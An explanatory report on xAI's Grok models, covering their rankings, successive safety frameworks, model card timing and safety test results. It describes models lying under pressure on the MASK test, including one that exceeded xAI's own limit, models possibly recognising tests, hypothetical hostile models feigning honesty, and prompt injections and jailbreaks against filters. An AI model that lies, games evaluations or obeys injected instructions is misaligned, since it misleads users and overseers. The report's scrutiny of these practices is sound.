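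The independent testing company Artificial Analysis also ranked Grok 4 first that month, with 73 points on its combined index, against 70 for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5 narrowly overtook it in August. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. The model would therefore predict very little caution from xAI, which led by three points for a month.

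Grok 4.1 reached the top of LMArena on 17 November 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro replaced it the next day. Grok 4.20 followed in early 2026 and Grok 4.3 in April, but by then xAI had fallen well behind, at least in office work. Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval, a test in which models produce the kinds of documents and analyses that professionals are paid for. Judges compare the results in pairs, which gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Grok 4.3 is rated 1085 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is rated 1490. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the judges would prefer GPT-5.5's work about nine times in ten.

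The recovery was quick. Grok 4.5, from July 2026, rates 1526, and Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, rates 1753. Both ratings appear in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI, as xAI had renamed itself that summer. The card is a company document, but outside firms ran most of its ability tests. The table compares Grok 4.6 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on six of these tests.

| Test | Kind of work | Tester | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
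|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Professional documents | Artificial Analysis | 1753 | 1849 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Questions about office files | Databricks | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work over case files | Vals AI | 15.8% | 11.7% |
| APEX-SWE | Software engineering | Mercor | 56.4% | 63.7% |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long programming tasks | Abundant AI | 31.9% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Hard command-line tasks | Harbor | 26.0% | 43.5% |

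Grok 4.6 was second on GDPval and first on the other two office tests, but fourth on Terminal-Bench and sixth on SWE-Marathon. It was weakest on long programming jobs, where a model has to keep working without losing track. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Grok, because the testers mostly ran it at its "high" setting and its rivals at "max". But xAI chose which tests went into the card, which could have favored Grok.

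According to *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (Hall, 2026), the headline claim at the release was that Grok matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This seems fair for office work, where Grok 4.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all five of the card's tests and Claude Fable 5 on four. But Fable 5 beat Grok on all five programming tests run by firms unconnected with xAI. The claim also left out Claude Opus 5, the strongest model on most of the tests. Grok came first on one programming test, CursorBench, which was run by Cursor, a company SpaceX had agreed to buy.

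xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that in the company's own comparisons it clearly beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on legal work and chip design. It was behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chip design. Its results on CursorBench were partly about price: it completed tasks for an average of $4.69, which put it ahead of versions of Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol that favour quality over cost. All this makes Grok 4.7 a frontier model by any ordinary definition, but it doesn't establish an overall rank.

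### How xAI caught up

xAI reached the frontier in about two years, as people often say. It released Grok 3, which was already leading one ranking, 23 months after its incorporation. Grok 4 came out 28 months after incorporation and three days short of two years after the company's public launch.

Computing power explains a good part of this. Grok 3 used more of it than any earlier model in Epoch's records and went straight to the top of LMArena. No start-up could have done that on a small cluster. But xAI's advantage in computing power did not last, and neither did its lead. Meta's AI lab was probably using about 60% more computing power than xAI at the end of 2025, yet it had not led the field that year. So a large cluster seems to have been necessary but far from sufficient.

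xAI also started with people who had done this work before. Its founding team came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had co-written the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, the method many developers use to adjust a model's weights during training. xAI did not have to invent the basic design of its models either. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a detailed account of using reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, the kind of training that xAI expanded for Grok 4.

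xAI could have begun its safety testing by borrowing in the same way, even if a young company might reasonably say that it had no time to develop new tests. By 2025 several rivals had published long reports on how they tested for dangerous capabilities. In 2024 a team that included Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, had released WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for building weapons.

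If xAI was short of anything it needed for safety work in 2025, it was more likely staff than computers. The Decoder mentioned high turnover that year, along with weak sales of Grok 4 to businesses. A company can order 100,000 chips at once, but it has to recruit experienced researchers one at a time, and they can leave.

Cursor, whose tool lets programmers hand work to AI models, came too late to explain the first two years, but it probably helped with the recovery in 2026. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was the first model xAI trained with the company. According to the Grok 4.6 card, xAI trained that model further on anonymised data from Cursor's users. More chips cannot produce such records of real programmers at work, which are difficult to get in any other way.

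It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from Cursor. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, xAI also lengthened a later stage of training, improved its methods and used Grok 4.5 to generate training examples for Grok 4.6. Grok's GDPval rating rose by 227 points in about five weeks, and GDPval mostly tests office work, where programming data should help less. For Grok 4.7, xAI trained a new base model and then trained it for longer on harder problems.

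In the second quarter of 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion, and by September Deutscher was listing Cursor among SpaceX's recent acquisitions. The price was slightly more than Epoch's estimate of the cost of the completed Colossus 2. SpaceX evidently no longer thought that Grok's main shortage was chips.

### Renting to rivals

xAI built its clusters to train Grok, but SpaceX now rents a large amount of computing power to other developers. It signed an agreement with Anthropic in May 2026 and one with Google in June, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, as The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports. It began with Colossus, the original Memphis cluster, and then expanded into Colossus 2. Epoch now lists Anthropic as the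 only user of the original site, where xAI trained Grok 4.

The Next Web says that AI revenue in the second quarter came almost entirely from renting out chips. SiliconANGLE's figures suggest a smaller share, $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion, though rental agreements do account for nearly all of the growth of about $1.8 billion. If Anthropic paid the full rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied $3.75 billion, or half of that quarter's AI revenue. The change in xAI's finances therefore reflects demand for computing power more than demand for Grok.

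Some accounts make this business sound better than it is. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* uses an earlier draft of the filing to calculate that SpaceX could recover its infrastructure spending in under a month. The draft gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two phases of Colossus 2. At about 430 megawatts, that comes to $1.2 billion, which is less than one monthly payment from Anthropic. But Epoch's estimate for the same two phases is $18.6 billion, or 15 monthly payments. The lower figure presumably leaves out the chips, which are most of the cost.

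The deal with Anthropic also suggests that xAI does not care only about winning, since a developer that did would normally keep its chips for itself. Anthropic's best model was ahead of Grok on most of the tests in the August card, and xAI's computers may now help it stay ahead. Musk may mind losing to Anthropic less than losing to OpenAI, or SpaceX may have needed the money before its listing more than xAI needed the chips for Grok. Either way, by mid-2026 xAI had more computing power than it chose to use itself.

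The chips xAI rents to Anthropic still count among its resources. Either company can cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice, so xAI could have them back within about three months. Until then, every 12 days it collects rent equal to the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

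## What xAI promised: four versions of its safety framework

Writing a safety framework takes a few people a few weeks, so xAI could always have afforded a good one. It issued its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* in February 2025 and the finished *Risk Management Framework* (2025) on 20 August. On 30 December it replaced that with the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and another version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. The table compares the clauses that changed most.

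| Clause | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Grok and other xAI models | Grok and other xAI models | xAI's frontier models |
| Limit on weapons questions | Left for later | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Same | No figure |
| Limit on lying (MASK) | Below 50%, as an example | Below 1 in 2 | Same | No figure |
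| Size of a catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Same | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| Staff who report breaches | Will be able to do so anonymously, without retaliation | Same | Can already do so | No promise about retaliation |

Over these sixteen months the framework gained a good deal of procedure and lost every figure that could have stopped a release.

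### A draft that never applied

The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", and by xAI's own dates it never covered a major version of Grok. Grok 3 was exempt because xAI released it the same month as the draft. Grok 4 was also exempt because it had begun training in about September 2024, five months before the draft, according to xAI's December 2025 framework. Grok 4.1 began training in about May 2025, but xAI had replaced the draft by the time it released that model.

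xAI had also promised an updated version within three months, which meant May 2025. It missed that date, released Grok 4 in July without a finished framework, and published one six weeks later. By then it was half a year past the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

Yet the draft had more numbers than anything xAI has published since. The company proposed limits for six tests of dangerous knowledge or skill, for lying, and for several measures of what a model values, such as gaining power. The limits were only examples, in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)", but xAI also wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok scored within them. On the same day as the August framework, xAI released its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which gives results for six of the same tests.

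| Test | What it measures | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | 65% | 87% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 47% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | 50% | 79% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50% | 43% |

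Grok 4 would have met only the limit on lying, and that is the only one xAI carried over.

This was probably less bad than it looks. xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards for the tests of knowledge and skill, and a version that refused dangerous questions would have scored lower. It also left out the VCT questions that include images. Some of the example limits were odd because GPT-4, by then nearly two years old, had scored 82% on WMDP-Bio. A limit on a model's knowledge also makes little sense for a developer that wants its model to be good at biology. Measuring whether the public version will help somebody make a weapon is more sensible, and xAI tried to do that in August.

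### The two limits of August 2025

The most carefully considered part of the August framework dealt with biological and chemical weapons. xAI identified five critical steps in making such a weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, and promised to stop Grok from giving substantial help with any of them. It worked out the steps with outside specialists, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, and it uses filters to block conversations that touch on these steps. With SecureBio, it also wrote a set of harmless and restricted questions, and it promised to deploy only systems that answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted ones.

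But outsiders could not check it. xAI did not publish the questions or specify whether its testers would try jailbreaks. In the Grok 4 card, xAI gave no result for this set, but reported answer rates of 0 to 1% on a much broader set of requests that showed clear criminal intent. That is probably an easier test, since people who want help with a pathogen have no reason to state their intent.

Even a pass would offer less protection than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would get an answer with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one wording will often block the next. But a jailbreak that works on one question also tends to work on many, so a low average over a fixed list of questions offers little reassurance once somebody has found a jailbreak.

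The other limit, for loss of control, was that xAI would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 1 in 2. xAI said it planned to add limits tied to other tests and repeated this word for word in December, but it had added none by the time it dropped both figures in June.

xAI also softened its plans for an emergency. In the draft, it *would* immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, *would* shut down a system that made a catastrophe more likely, and *would* investigate afterwards. In August it "may" do each of these things. It dropped a promise that outside experts would attack Grok's safeguards to test them, and it kept a clause allowing a release whose benefits outweighed the risks that a particular test had found.

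### How MASK works

MASK is short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, designed it to separate lying from ignorance. (One of the colleagues was Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser.) A model that gives the wrong date for a battle may simply not know the right one, so to catch a lie a tester first has to find out what the model believes. The test does this in three steps:

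1. The tester gives the model a role and a reason to lie. In one example, the model is a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.
2. The tester asks about the same fact three times without any pressure. For yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions check that the model's belief is consistent.
3. A second model turns each reply into a definite position, and a program compares them.

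The model lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which it lies. Evasive answers don't count as lies, nor do answers on subjects where the model has no consistent belief.

This way of counting makes xAI's limit looser than it sounds. A model could lie on 49% of the questions, dodge the other 51%, and still pass. Grok 2 lied on 63%, was honest on 14%, and did neither on the remaining 23%. Excluding that last group, it lied 82% of the time.

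The limit was not demanding by industry standards either. Ren and colleagues listed the rates of ten leading models in early 2025, and eight were already below 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 27%. The other two, DeepSeek-V3, at 54%, and xAI's own Grok 2, would have failed.

Grok 4 scored 0.43 on the day xAI published its limit of 0.5. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely move such a score by more than 0.03, so Grok 4 did not pass by luck. But it took the test with a system prompt instruction to be honest, and xAI did not publish its score without one. When Ren and colleagues gave a similar instruction to two older models from Meta's Llama 2 family, honesty rose by about 12 and 9 percentage points. If Grok 4 gained as much, it would have scored between 0.52 and 0.55 without the instruction, and failed. That is only a guess, because Grok 4 follows instructions far better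 than Llama 2 and may have gained more. xAI counted the instruction as a safeguard, which is reasonable as long as the instruction stays in place.

The following week, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit, with a dishonesty rate well above 0.5.

The MASK paper found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest. The rank correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Ren and colleagues think honesty probably depends more on design decisions and later training than on scale, so a developer with a bigger cluster would still have to work on it deliberately.

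### Whether MASK is the right test

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that assesses AI developers' safety work, wrote the fullest criticism of the August framework. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful model pursues goals its developers never intended.

In MASK, models lie mostly because they are following instructions. The zoo's assistant, for example, might promise a mammoth because its job is to promote the zoo. The loss-of-control scenarios that most worry Stein-Perlman involve a model that has its own aims and behaves well only as long as doing so earns people's trust. Such a model would have good reason to pass an honesty test. A model could also be honest about having harmful aims. A low dishonesty score is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, and a high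 one may show only that it is eager to please.

Stein-Perlman adds that even if MASK did measure the danger, 50% would be far too high, and that training models towards a good score would make the score less informative. He doubts that any existing test of this kind can give much evidence against catastrophic misalignment. He would prefer developers to audit their models for hidden problems, and to restrict and monitor them in case they are hostile. xAI had already partly conceded the point in its August framework, where it set the limit despite writing that a model might change its behaviour if it recognised a test, and that realistic tests were hard to build.

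The criticism is strongest against using MASK to approve a model's release. The test still has some use as a warning, because people who oversee a model cannot rely on its reports if it lies whenever its instructions favour lying.

One reader of the essay thought it should have criticised MASK more. The reader argued that models have known for years that they are AIs, so a model told that it works in a zoo's marketing department would realise it was being tested. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was likely but considered it a smaller problem. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had just lied, its answers matched the test's verdict 84% of the time. This suggests GPT-4o could tell that its statements were false, but it doesn't rule out that the model was only playing a role.

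Another objection, made in an online argument about xAI earlier that summer, was that safety frameworks commit companies to so little that nobody should judge a developer by them. The objector thought it mattered more whether a company speaks openly about the danger and supports strong regulation, and said Musk has a better record than most on openness. The reply was that a framework is still evidence of how hard a company has thought about the risks. A developer with no plan for a model with hidden aims has probably not prepared for one. That reply seems right, and even the objector accepted that a company should keep its promises. xAI had missed the three-month deadline it set itself.

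Stein-Perlman also disbelieved some of xAI's claims about its safeguards. AI Lab Watch reports that in the week after xAI said it had added these safeguards, Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions for making the nerve agent sarin, but it refused a week later. xAI also wrote that its security would stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. It gave no evidence, and a week later Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code base.

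In *AI #132 Part 2*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the criticism and called the use of MASK "deeply, profoundly unserious". A week after publishing his essay, Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreement. xAI kept the same limit in December.

### What California required

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after the date on xAI's third framework. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on those whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million, and xAI is well over both lines. Such a developer must:

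- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses and how it protects model weights, and then follow that framework;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
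- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, and not retaliate against them.

These size limits make it harder to test whether wealth makes developers careful. California law requires more of rich developers, so if rich developers there publish more about safety than poor ones, the law may be the only reason.

In the December framework, xAI stated that it complied with the act, and much of the new material matches the act's requirements. The act requires developers to explain how they use recognised standards, and xAI now named several. Developers must also consider models they use only internally, and xAI promised to review risks such as "oversight evasion" before using a model widely inside the company. xAI also added periodic audits, monitoring for critical incidents and some detail on how it protects model weights.

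xAI also took its definition of catastrophic risk from the act. Its earlier definition covered more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. California's threshold is lower, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California also counts harm from a model that evades human control or commits serious crimes without meaningful supervision. Its definition is narrower on cyberattacks, which count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs with Grok's help would generally not count. xAI avoided that gap by writing that the risks it covers were not limited to California's definition.

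The act lets developers choose their own thresholds and does not require good ones, so xAI could lawfully keep its limit of 1 in 2 on MASK. But the act does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Before 2026, a developer that broke its own limit suffered only embarrassment. Now it may also be breaking the law, which gives it a reason to keep its promises but also to make them vague.

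The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation. SpaceX's AI business took in that much roughly every 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would barely affect it. The state is still working out how to apply the act, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

xAI did not accept every new rule. At the end of the December framework it added a short account of its training data, as a separate California law, AB 2013, requires. The account is very general: the data came from the public internet, other companies, users, contractors and xAI itself, and ran to "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens", or fragments of text. xAI has also challenged AB 2013 in court. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, it argues that the law violates the First Amendment by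 compelling speech.

### What the European code changed

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a recognised way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

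On 31 July 2025, two days before the duties began to apply, xAI announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that signatories gain legal certainty. A developer that refuses may face closer scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). So although signing was voluntary, it was also the easier way to deal with a binding law.

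A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to identify the serious risks from its models, analyse each one, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it is not, add safeguards before going ahead. It must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, the use of a persuasive model to influence people on a large scale. It must also protect its models from theft, report serious incidents, and give its framework and its report on each model to the EU's AI Office.

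The June 2026 framework follows this sequence almost heading by heading. It adds harmful manipulation to xAI's list of risks and promises a full assessment of the company's frontier models at least once a year. Its security plans cover insiders and both state-sponsored and private thieves. It also makes safety evaluation a condition of public release, with a margin for error, and says xAI will proceed only if the risks are acceptable. These rules do not include the clause about benefits that outweigh a worrying test result. The changes are an improvement on paper, but a yearly assessment is infrequent for a company that released three versions of Grok in the three months after June.

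xAI still refers to thresholds and "risk tiers", but it no longer gives figures for them or names any test of dangerous knowledge. xAI had already begun to change MASK by then. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported a result on the standard 1,000 questions, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) used a modified version, which makes comparison with the old limit less certain.

European rules did not require xAI to remove its figures. The code calls for measurable risk tiers, so xAI may have numbers in documents that only regulators see. Those numbers would be a real check on xAI if regulators used them, but everyone else now has to rely on xAI's own judgment of what is "acceptable". California's act requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. The June document contains none, although xAI could have published one elsewhere.

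The timing suggests that xAI rewrote its framework mainly when the law was about to be enforced. It signed the chapter in 2025, yet neither the August nor the December version followed the code. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the EU can enforce its rules against new models only from 2026, and against existing ones from 2027. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, about a month after the new framework took effect. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, so they grow with its wealth and can be much larger than California's. MLex reports that before its listing, SpaceX told investors that the EU's AI Act, California's act and a similar New York law were particular regulatory risks for xAI.

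SpaceX's money is a weaker explanation. It became available in February 2026, and the next framework added procedures, but xAI could have afforded all of them before then. A shortage of money also couldn't explain why xAI removed two numbers.

### The promise to staff

A framework is easier to enforce if people who see breaches can report them. In the February 2025 draft, xAI promised to let employees report breaches anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". It repeated the promise in August. In December, just before California began to require an internal channel of this kind, xAI changed "will allow" to "allow", as though the arrangement now existed.

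In the June 2026 framework, xAI mentions "employee escalation" as one way to discover incidents, and "(anonymous) reporting channels" among the methods it may use to monitor models after release. It no longer promises protection from retaliation or says that staff can report imminent threats to government agencies.

Regardless of xAI's framework, California's act still protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but only when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. xAI's old promise was broader and covered any employee with a concern about any breach of the framework. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed a skipped test might now have no clear protection under the act or xAI's framework.

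### Other developers

xAI was not the only developer to loosen its promises. In February 2026 its rival Anthropic rewrote its own framework and gave up a pledge to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready in advance. It argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if the others carried on. This is much the same pressure as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, and Anthropic felt it without having Musk in charge.

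OpenAI's case is harder to classify. It began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Changing the rules as a model nears the limit looks suspicious, but OpenAI also added monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. xAI's framework has no such requirement for training runs. Matching OpenAI's monitoring would take about 123,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of the 615,000 that Epoch estimated xAI was using at the end of 2025 and more than the whole of the original Colossus.

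## What xAI disclosed when it released its models

xAI published its first model card on 20 August 2025, for Grok 4, 42 days after the model's release. Since then it has usually published a card on or near release day, and the cards have grown from about 8 pages to about 40. They contain a good deal of bad news about Grok, some of which xAI later stopped measuring or began to measure differently.

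### Release dates and card dates

The table uses the dates that xAI printed on its cards.

| Model | Release | Model card | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None by August 2025 | – |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | About 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
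| Grok 4.20 | Early 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unclear |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

Musk unveiled Grok 4 in a livestream late on 9 July, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). AI Lab Watch described the Grok 4 model card as xAI's first, so Grok 3 had been public for about six months without one when it appeared.

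Counting Grok 4.1's delay as zero is a little generous, because The AI Track's *xAI Launches Grok 4.1 Fast* reports that xAI quietly tested the model on real users from 1 to 14 November. The first users therefore had it 16 days before the card. Grok 4.20 was already public when xAI wrote its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), so the card could have been anywhere from on time to about three months late. Google offered a preview of Grok 4.3 from 27 May 2026, and Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* links to a model card in Google's own catalogue, but it is unclear whether xAI also published one.

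Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days later. This short gap may matter because California's act requires a large developer to publish its report no later than the model's release. The report doesn't have to be a model card, so xAI may have complied in another document. xAI also offered Grok 4.5 to programmers and businesses first, with the consumer apps and X to follow, so most Grok users could have read the card before they could use the model.

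Money does not explain when xAI began publishing model cards on time. It released the first Grok model with a same-day card on 19 September 2025, and Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) confirms the date. xAI was then losing billions of dollars a year, and SpaceX did not buy it until more than four months later. California's governor didn't sign the act until ten days after the release. The public criticism of Grok 4 in July and the European duties on developers, which began on 2 August, fit the timing better. xAI wrote that the Grok 4 card covered the versions available to customers "including in the EU". The criticism and the European deadline came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered more.

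### The argument over Grok 4

Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who had called the missing Grok 4 report reckless, admitted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but he said those companies at least did something to assess safety beforehand and wrote down what they found. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that xAI had handled safety in a "completely irresponsible" way. He objected that nobody outside the company could tell what safety training Grok 4 had received. He also worried that Grok's new companion characters would encourage emotional dependence.

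Both men worked for competitors, and Barak said this had made him reluctant to comment. But xAI had not published a report, and that is easy to check.

Dan Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. That answered Marks's charge that the company did nothing to assess safety, but not his charge that it had told nobody the results. The Grok 4 card later showed that xAI had run such tests, but it doesn't establish when. In its cards for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, xAI wrote that it had evaluated the models "prior to release". The Grok 4 card has no such statement. The omission may be accidental, and Hendrycks was in a position to know, so xAI had probably run at least some of the tests before he replied.

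Other developers had been late too, as Nolan pointed out at the time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI took about as long to publish the card for deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, arguing that the model was not at the frontier. xAI took about twice as long as Google, for a model that led one independent ranking, and it had no earlier cards to show that the delay was unusual. Google's delay also weakens the idea that wealth makes a developer careful, since Google was far richer than xAI and had been publishing model cards for years.

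### What users had before the card

The most important result in the Grok 4 model card is the score on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures the ability to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure and how to fix it. People mostly learn this skill through practice. Human experts average 22.1%. xAI reported that, on the questions without images, Grok 4 scored 60% in the version for software developers and 71% in the consumer version. xAI called biology its area of highest concern.

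These scores don't show that Grok could guide a beginner to a working weapon. Written questions don't test most of the manual skill that laboratory work requires, and xAI later noted that the human averages probably understate what specialists can do in their own narrow fields. Another public model, OpenAI's o3, had already outscored the experts in April 2025, with about 44% on the full test. Still, for six weeks anyone could ask Grok 4 virology questions, while nobody outside xAI had seen evidence of what it would refuse.

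xAI reported in the card that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of several thousand harmful requests, even with jailbreaks. But it tested the versions available in August, with a system prompt that stated its refusal policy and warned Grok about jailbreaks. xAI credited much of the result to these additions and gave no figures without them, so the refusal rate of the July version is unknown. xAI did write, however, that earlier generations of Grok had been willing to help with serious crimes.

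xAI had described the harmful requests behind the August figure as covering six languages. In November, in the card for Grok 4.1, it disclosed that it had mistakenly tested only the English ones for its earlier cards. Across all six languages, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of the requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. xAI deserves credit for admitting the error, because the requests are private and outsiders could hardly have found it.

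In the new results, jailbreaks made Grok 4.1 *less* likely to answer, with the rate falling from 7% to 2% in its reasoning mode. An attack that makes a model refuse more often isn't a serious test of its defences. Perhaps the model recognised xAI's standard jailbreak wordings as suspicious. If so, a new wording might work much better.

xAI tested its input filter, a separate model that screens requests before Grok sees them, more convincingly. The filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the testers added text meant to fool it, it missed 20% and 12%. The framework then in force allowed Grok to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, so the filter alone was good enough for plain biology questions and not for disguised ones. Grok itself might still have refused those that got through. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI repeated that the filter stopped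 almost all direct requests but left out the figures.

### Two more results above the limit

A company has a reason to make its product look good, so the most believable results in a model card are the unfavorable ones. The clearest example is in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the coding model lied on 71.9% of the questions in MASK, the test of lying under pressure. Six days earlier, xAI had promised to deploy only systems that lied on fewer than half.

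xAI explained that its safety training teaches the model to answer any request without clear criminal intent, which may include requests to say something false. It did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant, so it concluded that the result did not "pose serious concerns". There is something to this, since a programmer rarely asks a coding tool to play a dishonest salesman. But xAI had also written, in the same card, that people could use the model for general chat, and had given that as its reason for running the test. It mentioned neither the limit nor an exception to it.

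The Information reported the breach about five weeks later, after AI Lab Watch had pointed it out. Zach Stein-Perlman, who heads AI Lab Watch, accused xAI of breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". That seems half fair, because xAI did not announce the breach but did publish the number that proved it. Nobody outside the company would have known without the card.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) contains a similar case that attracted less attention. Grok 4 Fast can reason before it answers or skip the reasoning to save time. With reasoning it lied on 47% of the MASK questions, just within the limit, and without reasoning on 63%. xAI could argue that the limit applied to the model as a whole and that one mode passed. Grok 4.1 then scored 49% with reasoning, which on 1,000 questions is too close to 50% to rule out a true rate above it.

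The Grok 4 Fast card also shows that these scores are easy to change. When xAI added a short instruction to answer truthfully and correct false premises, the lying rate fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without reasoning. The rate without reasoning was still above xAI's limit. xAI did not include the instruction in the system prompt it deployed, but recommended that developers who cared about truthfulness add such an instruction themselves and keep reasoning switched on.

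### From Grok 4 to Grok 4.20

Besides MASK, xAI regularly used two public tests of models that act through software tools. AgentHarm measures how often a model carries out openly malicious tasks that take several steps, such as fraud or harassment. AgentDojo gives a model an ordinary task, such as dealing with a user's email, and hides instructions in the material it has to read, such as an instruction to send somebody the user's private data. The score is the share of these attacks, called prompt injections, that succeed. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

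| Model | MASK: lies | AgentHarm: malicious jobs | AgentDojo: successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 14% | 2% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 72% | 17% | 27% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 47% | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning | 63% | 10% | 3% |
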